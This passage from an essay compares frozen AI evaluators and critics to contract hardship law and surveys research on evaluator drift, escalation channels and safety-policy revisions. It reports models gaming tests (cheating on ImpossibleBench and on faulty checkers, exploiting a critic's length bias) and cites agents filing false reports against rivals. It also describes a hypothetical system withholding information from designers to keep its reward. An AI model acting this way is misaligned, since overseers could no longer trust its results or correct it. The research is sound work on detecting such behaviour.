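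The researchers trained a model for one round, then continued training it once with the criteria writer from that round and once with a writer they had updated on the improved model's answers. The older writer produced smaller gains on all four benchmarks of open-ended answers. This is fairly direct evidence that an evaluator can become less effective as the model it judges improves, though the test covered only one further round with small models, and other AI models graded the results.

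This system still keeps some parts fixed. The reward for splitting the answers is the same whichever half is judged better, since reversing every verdict leaves *p*(1 − *p*) unchanged. The researchers therefore also train the criteria writer on a fixed set of already ranked answers, and they keep the model that applies the criteria frozen.

### When a model outgrows its evaluator

The remaining kind of misfit is closest to hardship. People who build an evaluator assume it will score answers roughly like those used to build it. That assumption is a shared basis in something like the German sense, and training steadily changes that basis. Two papers from 2026 tested how much this matters. At first sight they disagree, but they use the word "critic" for different frozen parts.

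In *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the critic is a language model that gives advice. A model attempts a task, such as finding a product on a simulated shopping site. The critic writes eight diagnoses of what went wrong, and the model tries again with each one. In the full system, called ECHO, the critic keeps training alongside the model and gets a higher reward when its advice leads to a better second attempt.

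The researchers then froze the critic and kept everything else the same. The table shows results for the smaller of their two models and for a version trained with the same basic method but no critic.

| Task | Critic keeps learning | Frozen critic | No critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 90.03 | 83.60 | 82.37 |
| Household chores | 91.25 | 85.75 | 87.50 |
| Science experiments | 82.88 | 68.58 | 79.14 |
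| Searching for answers | 47.25 | 40.25 | 33.25 |

Freezing the critic lowered performance by 8.3 points on average. The paper gives 9.25, which does not match the rows in its own table. On household chores and science experiments, results were worse with the frozen critic than with no critic. With the larger model, the average loss was 5.98 points, and only the science experiments had worse results than with no critic.

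To explain this, the researchers collected failed attempts from early, middle and late training and had another AI model describe the cause of each failure. The common causes changed as training went on. Advice from early training about crude errors is of little use to a model that now makes subtle ones, and following it may do harm.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of staleness. The critic normally starts as a copy of the same untrained model, so freezing it from the start would also keep it from learning to give good advice. The shopping task is better evidence, because there the frozen critic did well early on and fell behind later.

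The critic in Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, gives a number, which estimates how likely an answer to a mathematics problem is to be correct. It learned this from about 563,000 answers that a program had checked against the correct solutions. The researchers then froze it and used it as the only reward for further training:

1. They took 512 answers from the model and corrected the critic's scores for a bias against long answers.
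2. They chose a cut-off, 0.5215, so that the critic would pass about as many answers as the checking program did. The two agreed on 93.4 per cent of the sample.
3. They trained the model for 300 steps or more, rewarding every answer above the cut-off, and never adjusted the critic or the cut-off again.

The researchers found no significant change in how often the critic scored a correct answer above an incorrect one during any of the stable runs they checked. But the best cut-off for passing an answer moved between 0.33 and 0.64 while the actual cut-off stayed fixed. At the start, the critic passed 0.5 to 1 percentage point more answers than the checking program did. By step 300 the gap was 4.5 to 5.4 points, so the critic was passing roughly 58 per cent of answers when only 53 or 54 per cent were right.

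The final model solved 41.1 per cent of problems across four test sets, slightly fewer than the 41.8 per cent solved by a model trained on the checking program's verdicts. This is weak reassurance, because the model they both started from already solved 40.0 per cent, so there was little improvement to lose. The experiments also covered only one small model, working mainly on mathematics.

The two papers are compatible. A critic that recognises correct mathematics answers has a stable target, because an answer that was right at the start of training is still right at the end. But good advice depends on the particular errors a model makes, which change. If a critic still ranks answers well and only its cut-off has drifted, someone can refit that one number on a few hundred checked answers, much as a court might adjust a price and leave the rest of a contract alone. If its advice no longer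 matches the model's errors, the critic has to be replaced.

Both papers also needed a fixed standard to show that the critics had drifted. The ECHO experiments measured success with each task's scoring rules, and *Unlocking the Critic* used a program with the right answers.

### Where the analogy with contracts fails

Hardship rules protect a party to a contract, but an evaluator has made no promise and loses nothing when its scores become meaningless. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's comparison, the evaluator is not a party, because the reward function corresponds to the contract itself. So it makes no sense to ask whether an evaluator deserves relief.

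The losses fall on people who rely on the scores. OpenAI uses its coding evaluations in decisions about safety and about releasing models. If tests reject correct answers, a model looks less capable than it is, and a company might release it with too few safeguards. The public, which never agreed to the test, would then bear part of the loss. Posner and Rosenfield ask who can bear a risk more cheaply. Here it is the developer, because the developer can check the evaluator and the public cannot.

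The owner of an evaluator can also usually replace it at will. OpenAI needed nobody's consent to drop SWE-bench Verified, recommend Pro, or change its mind a few months later, and CAIS needed none to change its dashboard. Most owners have no duty to keep an evaluator unless they have promised others they will, for example in a published safety policy. The main drawback of replacing one is that scores on the old and new tests are no longer comparable, which matters most when the owner's models were doing badly on the old test.

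The most important difference is that training against an evaluator can itself cause the misfit. A model in training keeps moving towards whatever the evaluator rewards, including its errors, whereas a shipowner's fixed price did not cause the Suez Canal to close. LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, illustrate the general point with a company that maximises profit within the law. If repealing some law would let the company earn more, it must already be operating at the limit of what that law allows. They prove that the best solution lies at such a limit for simple linear problems, but accept that it need not in general.

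*Unlocking the Critic* describes a critic that rated long answers lower than short ones to the same problem, even when both were right. When the researchers trained a model on these scores without first correcting them, it largely stopped working through the problems, so its answers became 73 per cent shorter within 100 steps. In another run, the model almost stopped finishing its answers, and the critic's ranking got worse. The critic had not changed, but training had pushed the model towards answers unlike any the critic had learned from.

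This also weakens LaCroix and Bengio's proposed solution. They argue that explicit rules leave gaps, and that standards which people or learning systems apply by judgement will work better for complicated goals. The critic is that kind of standard, since it learned from examples instead of following written rules, but the model still found a gap.

An evaluator may stop fitting what it judges even if it was checked carefully before being frozen. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained AI judges to compare short stories and then used them to train story-writing models. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered at once. But the judges that answered at once produced better story-writing models in seven of eight matched comparisons, measured by each model's best rating.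 One model trained by a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 on a scale like the one used for chess players, then fell to 501 as training continued.

Those ratings came from a larger AI judge, which was also frozen. It agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79 per cent of story pairs it had not trained on, but people wrote those stories. Nobody knows how well it judges stories a model writes after long training, so some of the fall from 803 to 501 could be the larger judge's error.

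If courts applied the rule against self-induced frustration here, developers would get no relief when they need it most, because they chose to train against the evaluator. But the rule protects the other party to a bargain, and the evaluated model has made no bargain, so the developers' choice would be a poor reason to keep using a bad evaluator.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss another difference between human agents and AI systems. Human agents have their own interests and need a reason to put their employer's first, while designers choose an AI system's goal. They think this difference is smaller than it looks, because the system pursues the reward its designers wrote, which may not be what the designers wanted. They also consider a more advanced system that predicts its designers will rewrite the reward and withholds information from them to keep the old one.

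## Who should be able to reopen a frozen evaluator

A party that asks to change an evaluator may benefit from the change, and one that benefits from a fault may not report it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that parties sometimes don't mention a gap in a contract because doing so would reveal something that worsens their deal. Courts deal with self-interest by letting one party make the claim and having someone else rule on it. Developers can separate these roles too, but they have to decide who fills each one. The candidates are the evaluated model, the developer, the evaluator, an outside body, and a trigger that the developer sets in advance.

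### The evaluated model

A model is often the first to find a fault because it works with the instructions and the tests together. It also has the most to gain from an easier test. Under the hardship rules, the party hurt by a change is in a similar position. It may ask for relief but cannot grant it to itself.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested what happens when a model can make such a claim. It took 349 programming tasks and added tests that contradicted the existing ones, so a model could pass only by cheating. The instructions told models to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. In one version, a model could also submit a fixed phrase that flagged the task for a human and ended the run.

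With that option, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. The effect was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated on about half the tasks without it. The option may have worked partly because it let the models stop, whereas they otherwise had to keep going for a fixed number of turns and received a message about each failed attempt. Scores on the solvable tasks fell only a little, so the models do not seem to have used the option to avoid much honest work.

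Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested the idea again with eight newer models and nine programming problems whose checkers had known faults. Some runs included a tool for reporting a fault, some a written policy against cheating, and some both. Each row of the table covers 360 runs.

| What the model had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
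| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

The share of problems solved correctly hardly changed. With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped cheating, and all the remaining cheating came from two Google Gemini models. One of these cheated more often with either measure alone than with neither. The tool came with instructions that told models reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so it is hard to separate the two effects.

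Models filed 154 reports, and 153 of them named the real fault. This is limited evidence of honesty, because every problem on which models had the reporting tool was faulty. The experiment cannot show how often a model would report a sound test that it merely found difficult. Gomez also cites research in which misaligned agents, working alongside other agents, filed false reports to eliminate competitors.

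Still, a reporting channel brings out information that developers would otherwise miss. Models expressed concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 797 of 1,800 runs, but mentioned it in their submitted answers in only 213. That is a good reason to let a model make a claim, though the risk of false reports favors having someone else decide it.

### The developer

The developer usually knows the evaluator best and can repair it fastest, but it also has an interest in the score. If it has promised others that it will apply a standard, changing that standard on its own resembles Russia's rejection of the Black Sea terms in 1870.

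In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. The policy works partly like a frozen evaluator because it sets thresholds for models that do not yet exist. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and included a commitment to pause. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

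Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives three reasons:

- The thresholds were more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.
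- Governments had acted slowly, and American policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might find the safeguards for the most capable models impossible to provide alone. Anthropic cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

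The first reason is the kind of misfit that justifies reopening an evaluator, since a test that cannot tell low risk from high risk no longer works. But it is a stronger argument for better tests than for a weaker duty to pause. The other two reasons resemble a plea of hardship, which would be difficult under most hardship rules because a party that foresees a risk and makes the promise anyway has usually accepted that risk. Anthropic writes that it recognised from the start that it might be unable to provide the later safeguards alone, and that it hoped governments would help by then.

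Anthropic's best answer is that it never gave up the right to change its mind. Holden Karnofsky, who works there, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's policy always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. If so, Anthropic used something like a hardship clause that lets one party leave without a ruling. But a reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of that post says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think the company broke its commitments. In a second post, Zvi objects that Anthropic can also change the new version at any time, so people have to trust the company to keep to it.

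In a contract dispute, a judge would compare the written reservation with the spoken assurances and ask what the listeners could reasonably have understood. Because the policy here is voluntary, a dispute over it is unlikely to reach a judge, and the people who relied on it can do little more than think less of the company.

The timing of a revision also matters. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of every version of the policy. In May 2025, it narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, and it put that standard into effect for the first time the same month. Anthropic calls the change minor, and it may have been, but a standard that is loosened just as it begins to apply should get an outside check. The log lists five versions between February and July 2026, including Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which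 has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the final decision on such changes stays inside the company. When Anthropic published its first policy, it said its board had to approve changes. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to represent the public interest, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, a staff group advises, management decides and a board committee oversees them. That version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and judges that it does not meaningfully raise overall risk.

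The two companies also write their own principles for how their models should behave, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls the Model Spec. OpenAI has asked members of the public for their views on these principles, and Anthropic has asked its models, but neither has given them a veto. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of part of the risk assessment, which is closer to a witness statement than to a vote.

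Anthropic paused even after dropping its promise to do so. On 30 November 2026 it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Version 3.1 had already stated that the company could pause whenever it thought this appropriate. A voluntary pause protects the public as well as a promised one while it lasts, but nobody outside the company can count on it happening or object when it ends.

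A developer can reasonably propose changes and carry them out, but it should not be the only judge of a change that makes its own obligations easier. Publishing old versions helps because outsiders can see what changed. Anthropic publishes old versions of its policy, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and target dates of goals the company has completed or altered.

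### The evaluator itself

An AI judge scores thousands of answers and could, in principle, detect when they stop resembling the ones it was trained on. Letting it update itself would be quick and inexpensive, but would make it a judge in its own cause, which the law has long forbidden.

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, studied image generators that grade their own pictures. In one arrangement, the grader stayed frozen while the generator trained. In the other, the two shared the components that training changed, so the grader changed too. In both cases, the generator's grades for its own pictures rose while an outside panel's ratings of them fell. On a fixed set of examples, the changing grader's chance of ranking the better of two pictures higher fell from 81 to 63 per cent, while the frozen grader's stayed at 81.

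As the generator changed, the correlation between the frozen grader's scores and the panel's fell from 0.76 to 0.18. The grader then updated itself five times, treating its own verdicts on new pictures as correct, which gave it no information about its mistakes. Each update helped briefly, but the best correlation reached fell from 0.50 after the first update to 0.19 after the last.

A small amount of outside evidence helped. When the panel rated one picture in 16 and the frozen grader rated the rest, the generator did better on two separate tests than when a comparable outside judge rated every picture. The panel was three frozen programs trained to predict people's preferences, so it was independent of the grader but could have faults of its own. The result comes from image generators, and judges of text or code may drift differently.

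An evaluator could have the more modest role of referring hard cases to someone else, as a lower court can refer a question to a higher one. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) examines a judge called Jev, which estimates the probability that an answer is harmful. If Jev is less than 93 per cent confident, a stronger AI judge can take over.

Referring an evaluator's doubtful answers to a stronger judge works only for mistakes the evaluator is unsure about. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers in one set, and those would never have reached the stronger judge. Raising the required confidence to 99 per cent cut the misses to about five but meant referring 63 per cent of all answers. Even a referral might not have helped, because no AI judge tested caught more than one of ten confident mistakes that people had identified. An evaluator's doubts are therefore one useful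 source of claims for reopening it, but its confidence is weak evidence that it still fits its circumstances.

### An outside body

An outside body is the closest equivalent to a court. METR, a non-profit research organisation, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol instead of one and said the figures were not robust.

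Publishing several figures shows how much a result depends on the method and avoids a ruling that the evidence cannot support. But a company can then quote whichever figure suits it, and anyone applying a threshold needs to know which one counts. Similarly, a court can admit doubt but still has to decide who pays.

ARC Prize, which runs the interactive puzzles called ARC-AGI-3, came closer to a ruling in September 2026. The dispute concerned the harness, the software that passes the puzzles to a model and manages what it can remember. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the one OpenAI preferred, which used memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. ARC Prize published both results on the same day under separate names, and it still uses the first to compare models.

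But both organisations were interpreting their own tests, so nobody independent reviewed their choices. An outside body may also depend on developers for access to models, money or unpublished information. Anthropic's plan for outside reviews of its risk reports shows how hard it is to remove this dependence completely. The reviewers must have no major conflicts of interest and will see reports with few or no redactions, but Anthropic chooses them, with the trust's approval. In many commercial arbitrations, each side appoints one arbitrator and a neutral third chairs, but the public appoints none of Anthropic's reviewers.

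Even a neutral reviewer may have no power over the result. The reviewers criticise Anthropic's reasoning in public, but the company still decides what to do, much as a state can ignore the conciliators' report in a dispute over Article 62.

### A trigger fixed in advance

If a preset trigger starts the review, nobody has to decide who may request one. A developer could promise to review a test every six months, or whenever the best model scores above 90 per cent. Price indexation and the ICC's 120-day limit work this way, and neither side can time them to its advantage.

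Chen and Pan tested a trigger for outside ratings during training. Their system kept two versions of the grader, one frozen and one still changing. When the two disagreed about a group of 12 pictures more than they had recently, the outside panel rated three of the pictures, starting with those the changing grader had overrated most. This produced better generators than spreading the same number of outside ratings evenly, and the advantage grew as the ratings became scarcer.

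A trigger is only as good as the quantity it measures, as the price index in *Alcoa* showed. Anthropic's old thresholds failed partly because nobody could tell whether a model had crossed them. Small samples can also make a trigger unreliable. Lee and colleagues chose Jev's 93 per cent requirement by applying a fixed rule to 100 examples. When the supplier released a new version of Jev, one or two of those examples would have been enough for the same rule to lower the requirement to 86 per cent. They therefore kept the old requirement, which still met the accuracy target.

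Triggers should probably start a review, and someone who can look at the evidence should then decide whether to change the evaluator, as in the price reviews in long-term gas contracts.

### One claim from start to finish

These roles can be combined in a procedure modelled on the law. Evidence supports some parts of it, but the other parts are only proposals.

| Step | Legal model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
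| Claim | Notice of hardship or force majeure | Experiments on programming tasks |
| Continued use of the old standard | Duty to keep performing during talks | None; a proposal |
| Independent ruling | Court or arbitrator | Experiments, mostly on artificial faults |
| Prospective change | Relief that runs from the event | Some practice; nobody has tested its effects |
| Re-validation | No close equivalent | One case study |

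Suppose a company freezes a set of 400 programming tasks in January. Under its published policy, a model that solves at least 81 per cent of them, or 324 tasks, needs stronger safeguards before release. In March a software update changes how one test writes dates. The task asks for the year first, but the test now expects the day first. In April a new model solves 323 tasks and fails this one because it followed the instructions.

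The model makes a claim by reporting the conflict through a tool, naming the task, the test and the contradiction. Staff and outsiders can make claims too. This matters because the company gains from leaving the fault alone, since one more pass would trigger the safeguards. The two experiments on reporting tools suggest that many models, though not all, would file such a report, and that a written policy against cheating would make them more likely to do so.

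The score stays at 323 until someone independent has ruled on the complaint, and the company does not edit the test. Otherwise, anyone could get an easier standard temporarily just by complaining. But a company cannot easily undo a release, so it should apply the safeguards in the meantime, as Anthropic says it did when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. If the company also trains on the task, it should suspend training on that task alone, so that the model does not learn to write dates wrongly. None of the experiments described here compares these arrangements with the alternatives.

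**Independent ruling.** The reviewer has to decide whether any program could satisfy both the instructions and the test. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, built a tool that can sometimes prove that none could:

1. One AI agent reads the instructions and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a formal description of what the program should do.
2. Another agent translates the tests into the same formal language, without correcting them.
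3. A third agent connects the two descriptions, and a small, well-understood program checks whether they conflict.

Anyone can rerun the last check without trusting the AI agents. But the proof covers only the translations, which may misstate the original. The researchers audited 60 proofs by hand and judged 52 faithful. The tool also assumes that the written instructions are right and the tests may be wrong, so a person has to decide which document states what the company wanted.

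The researchers tested the tool on programming tasks whose tests they had deliberately corrupted. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the tool proved a conflict in 51.1 per cent of these tasks, wrongly found no conflict in 8.1 per cent, and reached no conclusion in about 35 per cent. A panel of five AI judgments missed 39.8 per cent of the conflicts, but it wrongly reported a conflict in only 2.3 per cent of sound tasks, compared with 6.0 per cent for the tool. The tool also found nine of 22 real conflicts from public software projects.

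These rates show why a claim should come before the tool's check. If 20 of the company's 400 tasks were faulty and the tool checked them all, it would find about 11 of the faults and raise about 23 false alarms. If it checked only 20 tasks that models had reported, and half of those reports were right, it would find about six faults and usually raise one false alarm or none. These estimates assume that real faults resemble the artificial ones, but the result on the 22 real conflicts makes that doubtful. A person should therefore confirm each ruling and review any inconclusive result.

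**Prospective change.** The reviewer upholds the claim and the company corrects the test. The correction applies to every run since the March update, so the new model's score rises to 324 and the safeguards become compulsory. Scores from January and February stand. Applying the correction only from the date of the ruling would reward a company that delayed the review until after release. The company should publish the old and new results side by side, as ARC Prize did.

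Before using the corrected test, the company should confirm that a correct program passes it and an empty one fails. When Zhong and colleagues used an AI model to alter tests so that even a correct program would fail, the original fix or an empty change still passed between 3 and 9 per cent of the altered tests. A company that uses AI to repair its tests should expect some errors too.

An AI judge needs more checking than a single test. Lee and colleagues propose four stages:

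1. Before training, choose the question the judge will answer and the confidence it needs.
2. Compare its verdicts with people's on a fixed set of answers.
3. Train a model against it and watch whether more harmful answers get past it.
4. Have people label a sample of answers from the end of training.

If the supplier updates the judge, the developer repeats the second and third stages and checks that the old confidence requirement still works. If the developer replaces the judge, it repeats all four stages. The researchers fixed only the rule for choosing the confidence requirement before the study. They drew the other criteria from the study's results, so those criteria still need testing on new cases.

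The third stage matters because, as with the AI judges of short stories, good results on fixed examples do not guarantee good results in training. When the researchers rewarded a model with Jev's probabilities, the share of all its answers that were harmful and got past Jev fell in all 11 runs, according to their main reference judge. When they converted the same probabilities to pass or fail, that share rose in both runs. Jev itself had not changed, so even a small change in how a developer uses a judge's scores can call for another check.

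Comparing the two versions of Jev on 4,324 examples cost 14 cents, and they agreed on at least 98 per cent of the examples in each set. That agreement suggests that the judge had hardly changed, but it doesn't measure accuracy. In the set with people's labels, the old version had confidently passed 30 harmful answers and the new version passed 29. Without those labels, the developer would not have learned that the judge was still missing about one harmful answer in nine.
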